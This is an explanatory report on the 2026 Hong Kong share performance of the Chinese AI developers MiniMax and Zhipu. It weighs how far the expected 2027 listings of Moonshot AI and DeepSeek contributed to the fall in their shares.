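# Expected 2027 stock listings of Chinese AI model developers and their effect on MiniMax and Zhipu shares

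## MiniMax and Zhipu on the Hong Kong stock market, January to June 2026

MiniMax and Zhipu are Chinese developers of large AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. Both began trading on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, becoming the first companies in the world to go public with model development as their main business. Their shares rose many times over in the first half of the year but had lost most of that value by late October. That month, the press reported that rival developers were expected to list in 2027, chiefly Moonshot AI, the Beijing maker of the Kimi chatbot, and DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind the R1 model. It is hard to judge how much the expected listings contributed to the fall without knowing why the shares had risen so high.

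### The two businesses

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, in 2019. The company sells access to its GLM language models, mainly to organisations. According to Zhipu's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, 73.7% of revenue came from installing models on customers' own servers (on-premises). The rest came through the cloud, where developers pay per token (a fragment of text, often about a word) or subscribe. The state is a large customer. ChinaTalk's newsletter article *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, which draws on both companies' prospectuses, attributes 13.6% of on-premises revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to telecommunications customers and 29.4% to other public-sector clients. Zhipu's revenue more than doubled in 2025 to 724.3 million yuan (about US$105 million), but it lost 4.72 billion yuan. It spent 3.18 billion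 yuan on research and development, over four times its revenue.

MiniMax, a Shanghai company founded in 2022, sells mostly to consumers and mostly abroad. Its biggest earner is Talkie (Xingye in China), an app in which people chat with AI companions. About 20 million people a month used it in the first nine months of 2025, against 5.6 million for Hailuo AI, the company's video generator, but ChinaTalk noted that the average Talkie customer spent only US$5 in that time. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives revenue of US$79.0 million, up 159%, with 73% of it from outside mainland China, and a loss of US$1.87 billion. Most of the loss came from preferred shares held by early investors, which the accounts treat as a debt. That debt grew by US$1.59 billion in one year because MiniMax's valuation rose. The increase involved no cash payment, and the preferred shares became ordinary shares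 at the listing. Without that item and two smaller ones, MiniMax lost US$250.9 million, more than three times its revenue.

### How the January offerings worked

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. The company applies to the exchange, sometimes with a confidential filing that the exchange reviews before the public can read it. The company then publishes a prospectus describing its business and risks. Banks take orders within a price range, then agree with the company on one offer price that every buyer in the IPO pays.

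MiniMax began taking orders on 31 December 2025 at HK$151 to HK$165 a share. It set aside about 5% of the shares on offer for the Hong Kong public and 95% for international investors. The final price was HK$165, the top of the range. Zhipu's offer price was HK$116.20.

MiniMax listed under a chapter of the exchange's rules for specialist technology companies that cannot meet the ordinary financial tests. The cover of its prospectus, which saranormous has posted online, warns that such shares are volatile and can be overvalued because they are hard to price. Small investors still applied for more than 1,830 times the shares available to them, according to The Star's *MiniMax shares double in IPO debut* (2026), and borrowed much of the money to do so. AI Proem's newsletter post *First week of Z.ai and MiniMax's IPOs* counts over HK$253 billion of applications on credit for a public portion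 worth HK$220 million.

Much of a Hong Kong IPO is usually promised to cornerstone investors before the public can apply. In return, these investors accept a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell their shares. MiniMax had 14 cornerstone investors, including the internet group Alibaba and the fund manager E Fund. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* puts their subscriptions at about HK$2.7 billion, more than half of the HK$4.8 billion the company eventually raised. The cornerstone lock-ups ran for six months, to 8 July for Zhipu and 9 July for MiniMax. Most earlier shareholders also had lock-ups, of various lengths.

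Zhipu's free float, the part of its shares that can change hands, was tiny. The IPO raised about HK$4.35 billion, according to Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised on it. At HK$116.20 a share, that comes to some 37.4 million shares, of which cornerstone investors took 25.7 million. That left about 11.7 million, or 2.67% of the company, according to Huxiu's *同为大模型，为何智谱万亿，Minimax却腰斩？* (2026), an article from a Chinese business news site that compares the two shares. This count excludes the over-allotment, extra shares that banks may sell when demand is strong. Huxiu puts MiniMax's float at about 5%.

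Market value, by contrast, is the share price multiplied by all the shares, including those that holders are not allowed to sell. Zhipu closed its first day, 8 January, at HK$131.50, up 13%, which gave it a market value of HK$57.89 billion (Wang, 2026, *AI large-model company Zhipu gains more than 13% in HK debut*). MiniMax listed the next day and closed at HK$345, up 109% (RTHK, 2026, *MiniMax share price doubles on Hong Kong debut*). Its market value reached HK$106.7 billion (Wang, 2026, *MiniMax sees market value cross HK$100b after shares jump 100% on debut*). These prices come only from trades in the float. Zhipu has roughly 446 million shares, so every HK$100 that buyers of the few tradable ones added to the price raised its market value by nearly HK$45 billion.

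MiniMax and Zhipu listed early, despite large losses, because both had burned through too much cash, according to AI Proem, which talked to investors and analysts in Hong Kong. That seems overstated for MiniMax, which held US$1.05 billion at the end of 2025, enough to cover about four years of losses at that year's adjusted rate. But training costs keep rising, and a listed company can raise more money through a placement, a sale of shares to selected investors, usually below the market price.

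According to the same newsletter, some of those investors reasoned that if OpenAI was worth US$800 billion and Anthropic US$350 billion, then US$5 billion to US$10 billion was a fair price for a second-tier company, even one with only a slim chance of becoming China's best laboratory. This is a bet on a small chance of a large gain. It has very little to do with revenue and gives investors no obvious point at which to stop buying.

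### The climb, and what it meant against sales

Both shares kept rising after January, but they peaked three months apart.

| | MiniMax (HK$) | Zhipu (HK$) |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 165 | 116.20 |
| First day's close, 9 and 8 January | 345 | 131.50 |
| MiniMax's high, March | 1,330 | |
| Zhipu's high for May, 29 May | | 1,993 |
| Midday, 5 June | 575 | 1,300 |
| 22 June | 616.50 (close) | 2,980 (high during the day) |

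At its March high MiniMax stood at eight times its offer price. Zhipu on 22 June stood at more than 25 times.

Caixin's *解禁期临近 智谱、MiniMax两周时间股价接近腰斩* (2026), a financial magazine's report on the two shares, gives Zhipu 446 million shares, so the price of HK$2,980 implies a market value of about HK$1.33 trillion. The last full year of sales that investors could see was 2025. Zhipu's audited revenue for that year, 724.3 million yuan, comes to roughly HK$822 million at the exchange rate used in The Standard's *Chinas Zhipu posts 132 percent rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. Then:

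HK$1,330 billion ÷ HK$0.822 billion ≈ 1,600

At Zhipu's peak, buyers were paying about HK$1,600 for every dollar of the previous year's sales. In January the analyst Douglas Kim had valued Zhipu at HK$223 a share, using an already generous multiple of 100 times sales. MiniMax's market value peaked in March at over HK$380 billion, about 600 times its 2025 revenue.

Because Zhipu is growing so fast, comparing its market value with last year's revenue makes the shares look more expensive than a comparison with annual recurring revenue (ARR) does. ARR projects current subscription and usage revenue over a year, and is an estimate rather than audited sales. Huxiu puts the ARR of Zhipu's cloud business at about 1.7 billion yuan in March. Zhipu's market value at its June peak was still nearly 700 times that figure, compared with Huxiu's revenue multiples of 34 for OpenAI and 22 for Anthropic. If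 Zhipu's ARR doubled every year and its share price stayed at the June peak, its multiple would take more than four years to fall to OpenAI's.

Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* shows revenue of 953.9 million yuan, five times that of a year earlier. Even with that figure doubled to approximate a full year, Zhipu's market value at its June peak was still more than 600 times sales.

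### Why the two shares parted

In January investors preferred MiniMax. Its consumer apps and foreign customers seemed to promise faster growth, and its business looked more mature, according to *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong* from the technology news site TMTPost. During the spring, investors' preference shifted toward Zhipu. Agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, spread quickly through the open-source project OpenClaw, and they use far more tokens than a chat does. Anthropic was also growing fast by selling to businesses. Zhipu had bet early on coding and agents and already had business and government customers, so it looked to investors like the nearest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic.

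Investors could also judge the companies by what they charged for their models. Zhipu raised prices by 83% in the first quarter for its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call a model. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said usage still rose 400%. JP Morgan analyst Olivia Xu, cited by China Daily (2026) on 1 April, saw this as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability. This outweighed poor results, with revenue below the average forecast and a net loss almost a billion yuan above it. MiniMax was less successful at raising prices. It launched its M3 model on 1 June at about twice the price of the previous one, then halved the price about a week later.

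Zhipu's price rise is weaker evidence of its quality than it seems. The company said that it had been short of computing power since February and that demand exceeded supply, and a seller can raise prices in a shortage without offering a better product. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell from 50% in the first half of 2025 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although investors could not know that in June. MiniMax's business was growing while its shares halved. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* shows revenue of US$116.6 million for the half-year, nearly four times the figure a year before. Investors had mostly changed their minds about which kind of customer would pay.

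Both companies' shares dropped sharply at the start of June, after they announced plans for second listings in Shanghai and as the July lock-up expiries approached. TMTPost suggested that investors may also have been paying a smaller scarcity premium, the extra they will pay when few comparable shares exist, because Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for US listings. On 8 June both companies joined the Hang Seng Tech Index, which tracks Hong Kong technology shares, but their shares kept falling. On 12 June Zhipu closed at HK$1,097, 45% below its May high.

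The next morning developers outside the United States learned that they had lost access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest models. That afternoon Zhipu opened its new model, GLM-5.2, to everyone, saying that frontier intelligence should not belong to a few. On Code Arena, a site where users compare models' code without knowing which model wrote it, GLM-5.2 ranked second to Fable 5, which made it the best model there that people could still use. It also ran on chips from Huawei and other Chinese makers, so buyers had less reason to worry about another cut-off from abroad. Five days later Elon Musk predicted that Chinese models would reach Fable's level around the first quarter of 2027, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie replied publicly that it would not take that long. Huxiu treats the exchange as the moment when investors began to see Zhipu as a world-class competitor rather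 than a follower.

On 22 June the shares rose as much as 42% and reached HK$2,980. They had gone up 2.7 times in ten days.

A new source of customers explains the direction of that move, and the timing fits closely, but it explains the size less well. A single model release, even a luckily timed one, is unlikely to have nearly tripled a company's lifetime prospects, and nobody yet knew how long Anthropic's models would stay unavailable or how many of their users would switch to Zhipu and stay. The small float probably accounts for much of the rest, since many buyers were competing for a few per cent of the shares. Huxiu thinks the supply of shares also contributed to the gap between the companies, because Zhipu's float would stay below 10% after July, while close to half of MiniMax's shares were about to become tradable.

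### The second market in Shanghai

The STAR Market, where both companies hoped to list next, is the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, and like Hong Kong it can admit loss-making firms. Its shares trade in yuan, mainly among mainland investors. Holders cannot simply swap Hong Kong shares for Shanghai ones, so a company listed in both places can have two quite different share prices. Hong Kong investors, according to TMTPost, reward global expansion and shares that are easy to trade, while STAR Market investors talk about "hard tech" and replacing foreign technology. That focus suits Zhipu, with its government customers and its work on Chinese chips. Zhipu had made a preliminary filing for a mainland listing in April 2025, before it chose Hong Kong to reach overseas investors. It now planned to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, including 12 billion for its next models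 and the computing to train them.

Before a company can apply to list in Shanghai, its bank has to prepare it under the regulator's supervision. Zhipu went from registering for this step to the final check in 11 days, a process that normally takes months. Listing in Shanghai is harder for MiniMax because it is incorporated in the Cayman Islands. A company incorporated and already listed outside mainland China needs either a market value of 200 billion yuan, or 20 billion yuan plus a finding by the regulator that its own technology leads internationally.

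MiniMax met the first requirement at the start of June. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) put its market value at HK$263.5 billion, roughly 230 billion yuan. Three weeks later Huxiu put it at about 150 billion. A lower share price in Hong Kong makes the Shanghai listing harder to get, and doubt about that listing gives investors another reason to sell their Hong Kong shares.

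## Moonshot AI and DeepSeek prepare to list, July to September 2026

While MiniMax and Zhipu worked on second listings in Shanghai, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek were preparing their first. By mid-September, press reports said that Moonshot was applying to list on the Hong Kong exchange and that DeepSeek was planning to list on the STAR Market in 2027. Neither company had publicly confirmed a plan. Nearly all the detail in these reports came from anonymous sources, and some of the reports are much more reliable than others.

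### Moonshot's business and its price

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua professor who had worked at Meta and Google, co-founded Moonshot in early 2023. It sells subscriptions to its Kimi chatbot and charges businesses to use the models behind it. In mid-July it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Moonshot said only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were more capable overall. The testing firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks, a first for a Chinese open-weight model, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report.

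Within 48 hours of K3's launch, requests had nearly used up Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped selling new consumer subscriptions, according to *AI六小虎IPO大年*, an overview of the sector on TMTPost's Chinese site (钛媒体). Moonshot therefore had an obvious use for more money, and investors were offering it at rising valuations, from US$10 billion at the start of the year to US$20 billion in May and US$35 billion in July. By September the company was seeking a valuation of US$50 billion, before counting the new money.

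Moonshot's ARR had tripled between March and mid-June, but only to US$300 million, so the US$50 billion valuation it was seeking was about 167 times ARR. Zhipu's market value was also close to US$50 billion on 11 September, but its annualised revenue was about US$1.6 billion at the end of August, a multiple of roughly 31. Moonshot was therefore asking private investors to pay around five times as much per dollar of revenue as Zhipu's shareholders were paying. The gap may have been smaller, because Moonshot's revenue figure dates from before K3.

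### The move out of the Cayman Islands

Moonshot could not list in Hong Kong the way MiniMax had. Both companies started with a red-chip structure, in which a holding company, usually in the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, sits above the Chinese business. Foreign investors buy shares in the holding company, which is also the company that lists. In sectors where China restricts foreign ownership, such as the internet, the holding company often controls the Chinese business through contracts instead of owning it, a variant called a variable interest entity (VIE).

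Chinese companies had raised money abroad in this way for over two decades. On 17 March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* reported, from unnamed sources, that regulators had begun to discourage such companies from applying to list in Hong Kong. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) later acknowledged part of this. Macau Daily Times' *Capital markets* quotes it as saying it had told a "small number" of red-chip firms to dismantle their structures because some such firms had unclear ownership and a higher risk of breaking rules.

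This worked much like a ban, though it was not one. Chinese companies need the CSRC's approval to list overseas, which includes listing in Hong Kong. According to ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*, the CSRC had asked some applicants to move their legal home to China before it would approve them. The law firm Withers says the aim is to get companies to list H-shares instead, which are shares sold in Hong Kong by companies incorporated in mainland China.

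In April, Beijing blocked Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. The Decoder, citing The Information, lists the attempted purchase among the reasons for the regulator's warning. A foreign parent company makes it easier for control of a Chinese AI firm to pass abroad, which helps explain why officials became concerned about a legal structure they had long tolerated.

Undoing the structure is slow because every shareholder in the offshore company needs an equivalent stake on the mainland or their money back. Caixin Global (2026) put Moonshot's offshore investments at US$2.2 billion and the time needed to fully unwind the structure at six to twelve months. A company may also lose some future investors, since foreign funds find it harder to invest in a mainland company.

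Moonshot was still considering the overhaul on 21 April, so on Caixin's estimate it would finish between late October 2026 and the following spring. Bloomberg reported in July that the overhaul had started. In early September, The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* described it as complete. That was probably premature, since Seyfferth (2026), in *Moonshot AI löst vor dem Börsengang die Cayman-Holding auf*, was still describing the dissolution of the Cayman company in mid-November.

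### Moonshot's plan, report by report

Moonshot had been considering a Hong Kong IPO since early in the year and had talked to the banks China International Capital Corporation (CICC) and Goldman Sachs. PEdaily, a Chinese investment news site, published the first report with a timetable on 18 July. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had sent its investors a shareholder resolution, a formal request for their consent to a listing, and that the IPO could come within six months. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources, and Moonshot did not answer a request for comment sent outside business hours.

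The resolution makes this report more reliable than most. A company has little reason to ask all its shareholders for formal consent to a listing it is only considering, and many people must have seen the document. The six-month timeline was much less certain. It pointed to January 2027, which was the earliest date Bloomberg's sources thought possible.

At the start of August, a rumour spread that Moonshot would file its listing application that month. National Business Daily quoted a person familiar with the matter who called this untrue. TechNode's *Insider says report of Moonshot AI filing for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) noted on 3 August that the denial came from this person and not from Moonshot. A month later, TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) attributed the denial to Moonshot. The first account is more likely to be right, because TechNode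 wrote it soon after the denial and took care to specify who had made it. The denial covered only August, and 钛媒体 dates the filing to 2 September, so the denial may have been accurate.

LatePost, a Chinese business news outlet, broke the news of the filing that same day. Moonshot had reportedly submitted a confidential A1 application, the form that opens the Hong Kong exchange's review. The company told reporters it had no comment and nothing to disclose. China Money Network, summarising a longer news story, gave the target as US$3 billion and named CICC, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank as the banks involved. It added that the timetable depended on regulators.

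On 4 September Bloomberg reported that Moonshot could raise up to US$5 billion, more than previously reported, and list as early as the end of 2026. It too said that Moonshot had filed confidentially, and it added Bank of America to the list of banks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, noted that the target had been closer to US$3 billion the day before and advised treating the new figure as unsettled.

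The filing very probably happened, since separate newsrooms reported it and largely agreed on the banks. The sum and the date were still changing. Banks often sound out investors before fixing the size of an IPO, and those investors talk to reporters. Even the lower target was about two and a half times what MiniMax and Zhipu had raised together in January.

Because the filing was confidential, an investor deciding whether to hold Zhipu shares or wait for Moonshot could try Moonshot's model and see an ARR figure from June, but could not see its audited revenue, loss or gross margin.

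By 10 September Moonshot was also exploring a listing in Shanghai, according to *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026), which relayed a report in the South China Morning Post. The reported reasons were its need for cash and worry about the queue in Hong Kong, where Law.asia counted almost 500 applicants waiting for the exchange's listing committee in May. The next day 钛媒体 reported that the Shanghai listing would follow the one in Hong Kong, that the target was still US$3 billion, and that trading would begin in the first quarter of 2027 at the earliest. That is later than Bloomberg's date but close to the original six-month timeline.

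### DeepSeek's first outside investors

Liang Wenfeng, who also runs the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded DeepSeek in 2023. High-Flyer owns the company, and until 2026 the fund and Liang himself paid nearly all its costs. DeepSeek publishes its models openly and charges little for access to them. Its managers told prospective investors that research would come before short-term sales, according to *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026).

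In May, Liang told investors that DeepSeek could lose momentum without money to keep its best people and buy more computing power. Rivals had been luring its researchers with stock options, which are worth more when outside investors have valued the company issuing them highly, and are easier to turn into cash once it has listed. The Information also reported that Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed DeepSeek and prompted the fundraising.

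According to *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026), DeepSeek opened funding talks in April at a valuation of about US$10 billion. Interest from Tencent and Alibaba pushed the valuation past US$20 billion within days, and the round closed in June at around US$50 billion. DeepSeek raised just over 50 billion yuan (US$7.4 billion). Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Close to Sealing $7 Billion Funding in Historic AI Deal* (2026) named Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the two largest investors then signing up, and said a state AI fund was also taking part.

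Commercial investors, including Tencent, CATL and the online retailer JD.com, accepted unusual terms, with a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, according to reporting by The Information cited in *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush* (Gordon, 2026). The state fund got voting rights and no lock-up. Liang invested 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else. On these figures, the round covered about 14% of the company, and the investors other than Liang together received less than 10%.

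Liang therefore kept control. If the five-year lock-up runs from June 2026, the commercial investors cannot sell until 2031, even if DeepSeek lists in 2027. MiniMax's and Zhipu's cornerstone investors had to wait only six months.

### DeepSeek's plan for Shanghai

In mid-July, within a month of the round's closing, three news organisations reported versions of the same IPO plan, each citing its own unnamed sources.

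Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had begun preparing for a mainland IPO, was talking to accountants and banks, might apply before the end of 2026 and hoped to list in 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026) says Bloomberg's sources warned that the dates could change. According to DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), DeepSeek planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December and would file in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on when they were ready.

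The Wall Street Journal gave the most precise timing, with sources expecting DeepSeek to apply by the end of 2026 and list in Shanghai as early as the second quarter of 2027. This is according to a Chinese summary of the article, 金融界's *DeepSeek拟明年第二季度在上海上市，梁文锋开启新融资* (2026). DeepSeek had not responded to a request for comment. The third account, from The Information, cited three people who said DeepSeek might list in Shanghai in 2027. On 17 July, 虎嗅's *梁文锋“狙击”闫俊杰* (2026) noted that DeepSeek had still not confirmed the news.

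Three newsrooms reported the same place and year, which is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek meant to list, though weaker than three independent accounts would be. DeepSeek was seeking new private funding that same month at a valuation of about US$71 billion, and some of the reporters' sources were probably investors it had approached. Such investors are more willing to pay if they expect to be able to sell their shares on a stock exchange soon, so DeepSeek had reason to give them an optimistic date.

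Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had told some prospective investors that it was suspending the private round. One cause was Liang's annoyance at online posts of his alleged remarks to earlier investors about China's lag behind the United States and its dependence on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg could not verify the posts. A month later, The Information reported that the round was going ahead at full speed. No one reported that the suspension had stopped the IPO preparations, but it does show how quickly Liang could put off a deal.

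Reported figures for DeepSeek's revenue also varied. In July The Information's sources put it at US$400 million to US$500 million annualised. In August they put actual revenue for the first seven months of the year at 475 million yuan (US$70.7 million), about ten times its revenue for all of 2025, with a net loss. At the annualised rate, DeepSeek would earn US$70.7 million in about two months, so either sales surged just before July or the annualised figure counted revenue more generously. The US$71 billion valuation was roughly 140 to 180 times annualised revenue, but nearly 600 times the seven months' revenue scaled up to a year. Investors would need a prospectus with audited accounts to know which multiple to use.

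### Why Shanghai, and on what conditions

The choice of Shanghai fits a pattern Gordon describes. Companies that China regards as national champions, especially those replacing technology that US export controls restrict, tend to list on the mainland first. The memory-chip maker CXMT and the chip designer Moore Threads both did. Large internet companies still mostly prefer Hong Kong and its international investors.

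On 17 June the Shanghai exchange had also made listing easier for AI model developers by publishing a guideline on how they can use the STAR Market's fifth listing standard, which requires neither profits nor large revenue. An applicant's main business must be developing its own large models or providing services or applications based on them. It needs a clear lead in core technology or a leading role in a national AI project. At least one of its models must already be on the market and in large-scale use. The applicant must also rank in well-known model evaluations and disclose figures such as how many people use its models and how often.

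DoNews said the guideline might as well have been written for DeepSeek. A company with famous models and little revenue does gain most from a test that puts technology first, but the guideline was also open to other developers, including Zhipu and, if it pursued the idea, Moonshot.

### The approvals still to come

Each company had to satisfy both an exchange and the CSRC. In Hong Kong, the exchange reviews the application and its listing committee decides whether the company may go ahead. The CSRC separately decides whether a Chinese company may list there. In Shanghai, a company first goes through supervised preparation, as Zhipu did. The exchange then examines the application, and regulators again make the final decision.

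| Position in mid-September 2026, as reported | Moonshot | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Hong Kong, perhaps also Shanghai | Shanghai's STAR Market |
| Parent company | Moving from the Cayman Islands to the mainland | Owned by a mainland hedge fund |
| Application | Confidential filing, about 2 September | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Accounts open to the public | None | None; statements due by end of December |
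| CSRC's approval | Still needed | Still needed |
| Earliest date for trading | End of 2026 or first quarter of 2027 | Second quarter of 2027 |

Moonshot was further along than DeepSeek, but its approval may have been harder to predict. Gordon warned that the CSRC's consent to a Hong Kong listing could be uncertain for companies in strategic technologies. DeepSeek was preparing to list where officials wanted such companies to list, and it had a state fund among its shareholders. Both listing dates depended heavily on the CSRC, and nobody had reported a commitment from it.

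### StepFun and the smaller developers

StepFun, a Shanghai company that develops general-purpose models and puts them into phones and other devices, also planned to list. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup StepFun reportedly plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026) relays a February report in which Bloomberg's sources said the company was considering a Hong Kong IPO of up to US$500 million, possibly in 2026. StepFun too had to move its legal home back to China, and The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure* cites three sources for its decision to do so.

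StepFun moved faster than Moonshot. According to 钛媒体, it finished the restructuring in April and raised nearly US$2.5 billion in May. It still aimed to list by the end of 2026, but rumours that it had filed remained unconfirmed on 11 September. With less than four months left, a delay into 2027 was a real possibility, although no report had yet given a 2027 date.

The same article puts the listings of two smaller developers, Baichuan and 01.AI, in 2027, without naming an exchange, a quarter or a source. Both have stopped trying to build ever larger general models. Baichuan now concentrates on medicine, and 01.AI sells AI services to companies instead of training its own base models. Their listings would add to the supply of Chinese AI shares, but an investor who wanted a direct alternative to Zhipu would look first to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

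## October 2026: the reports of 2027 listings and the fall in the shares

*Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported on 7 October 2026 that Moonshot was preparing to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. On 22 October, MiniMax closed below its offer price for the first time, and Zhipu closed about 85% below its June high. Most of the fall came before October, and the news on October's worst days was mostly about other subjects, so the report was probably not the main cause.

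### What the October reports expected

Most of Kitson's figures had been reported before. Moonshot hoped to raise as much as US$5 billion, the upper figure Bloomberg had given in early September. A recent private funding round had valued it at around US$50 billion, so investors had apparently accepted the valuation it was seeking in September. Kitson put the valuation in a round earlier in the summer at US$31.5 billion, a little below the US$35 billion in other reports. The lower figure may leave out the money raised in that round.

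The article added that Moonshot could start preliminary talks with investors in October to gauge demand for the shares. Kitson also reported that government agencies had opened data security investigations involving Moonshot and DeepSeek, and warned that the timetable and the sum could change as a result. The investigations are an obstacle for a company that needs the CSRC's approval, since the regulator could wait until they end.

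Kitson took the story from the business site Business AM and named no sources, so the story alone is weak evidence. The date is more credible because 钛媒体 had already reported in September that trading would start in the same quarter at the earliest.

It was also slightly later than the end of 2026, the earliest date in Bloomberg's September report. On 7 October, an investor who feared that Moonshot's IPO would draw money away from Zhipu could therefore expect it a little later than a month before. If share prices respond to new information, this news should have helped MiniMax and Zhipu slightly or had no effect. The investigations also made the listing less certain, although they could have worried investors in any Chinese AI company.

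DeepSeek appeared in Kitson's article only because of the investigations. The expectation that it would list in 2027 still rested on the July reports.

Kitson described fundraising by AI companies in Hong Kong as reaching unprecedented heights, but did not connect Moonshot's plan with the price of MiniMax or Zhipu shares. The journalists who explained the fall on 22 October did not blame the planned IPOs either. East Money's *MiniMax破发！大模型价格战白热化 双雄回撤均超八成* (2026), from the research centre of a Chinese financial site, pointed to a weak Hong Kong market, a price war among model developers, lock-up expiries and hesitant mainland buyers. Phoenix's *MiniMax，回吐上市以来全部涨幅* (2026) attributed the fall to competition, high costs and slow progress in turning models into sales. now.com財經's *【AI泡沫快爆？】MiniMax「人踩人」急瀉逾7% 插穿招股價*, from a Hong Kong financial news site, cited a run of bad news about AI and a weak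 market.

News reports of the fall don't cite the listings as a cause, but this is only weak evidence that they weren't one. Reporters explaining a one-day fall look for something that happened that day or that week. If investors had been selling Zhipu gradually since July to make room for Moonshot, reporters would have had no recent event to cite.

### How far the shares had fallen before October

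MiniMax's shares fell HK$1,169 from their March high to their close on 22 October, and HK$1,107 of that fall, about 95%, had happened by 13 July. They closed at HK$222.60 that day, having lost nearly 40% in three trading days after the company's largest lock-up expired, according to 证券时报's *MiniMax三天重挫近40%，跌破上市开盘价！原因是* (2026).

On 18 July, five days later, PEdaily published the first report with a timetable for Moonshot's IPO. Some investors may have guessed earlier that rivals would list, since Moonshot had been talking to banks for months. But the fall in the shares was nearly complete before anyone reported a 2027 listing, so those reports cannot have caused it.

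The timing is less clear for Zhipu. On 11 September its market value was still close to US$50 billion, or very roughly HK$870 a share. That was about 70% below the June high, so most of its fall had also happened by then. But Zhipu lost nearly half of its remaining value in the next six weeks, while MiniMax lost 28% over a period more than twice as long, from 13 July to 22 October. Moonshot's filing, its US$5 billion target and its plan for a second listing in Shanghai had all become public only days before 11 September.

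If the expected listings did lower either company's share price, it was more likely Zhipu's, in September and October. Zhipu also had more to lose from a rival, because investors had valued it as China's nearest equivalent to Anthropic and Moonshot could now compete for that description.

### From DeepSeek's outage to MiniMax's new model

On 15 October the Hang Seng Index, Hong Kong's main share index, fell 251 points, about 1%, and dipped below 24,000 during the day. In its headline on the market close, now.com財經 blamed a major outage at DeepSeek for the fall in AI shares.

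DeepSeek competes with both listed companies, so its outage gave customers who could not reach its models a reason to try Zhipu's or MiniMax's. The outage could still have hurt the two companies' shares if investors took it as a sign that Chinese developers in general lacked the computing power to serve their customers. Moonshot and Zhipu had both run short of computing power earlier in the year.

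The next morning the same site ran a headline that called the fall a small crash set off by interest rates. Higher rates reduce what a distant profit is worth today, because an investor can earn more by lending the money out. This most affects companies like MiniMax and Zhipu, which lose money now and might make a lot of it years from now. Rates can also explain the fall in the whole index better than an outage at one unlisted company can. Neither headline mentioned DeepSeek's plan to list.

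MiniMax released M3.1 Flash on the evening of 19 October. 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026), which reprints a report from the Shanghai news site The Paper, gives the model's price as 1 yuan per million input tokens and 4 yuan per million output tokens. Both were less than half what MiniMax charged for M3. The company said the new model was better at programming, cybersecurity and operating a computer, and ran nearly three times as fast. A Pro version was to follow soon.

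Phoenix reported that the model's launch failed to impress investors and made the selling worse. But large banks praised the model and thought it would help MiniMax earn money sooner, according to now.com財經. MiniMax also revealed that it had made "Space Rabbit", a model that had become popular while its developer was anonymous.

Both accounts can be right, because a price cut can have different causes. If faster software made each token cheaper to produce, as it usually does, MiniMax could halve its price without hurting its margin. But investors could also suspect that it had cut the price because customers would not pay more. They had seen the shares drop in June, when MiniMax halved the price of M3.

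Investors' reaction to the model is difficult to isolate because AI shares in general were already falling sharply on the morning after the launch. The Hang Seng closed 319 points down that day, again below 24,000.

### 22 October: MiniMax falls below its offer price

MiniMax shares opened slightly higher on 22 October but soon fell, trading as low as HK$158.10 and closing at HK$160.70. Zhipu shares fell as low as HK$447 and closed at HK$460.80, down 7.1% on the day.

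| | MiniMax | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|
| Offer price, January | HK$165 | HK$116.20 |
| Highest price during trading | HK$1,330 (March) | HK$2,980 (22 June) |
| Close on 22 October | HK$160.70 | HK$460.80 |
| Change from the high | −88% | −85% |
| Change from the offer price | −3% | +297% |

Zhipu and MiniMax shares had fallen by similar proportions from their peaks, but investors who bought at the IPO price had very different results. Those who bought Zhipu shares in the IPO and kept them still had almost four times their money, while those who did the same with MiniMax had a small loss. The large funds that bought new MiniMax shares at HK$268 in the July placement had lost 40% in about fifteen weeks.

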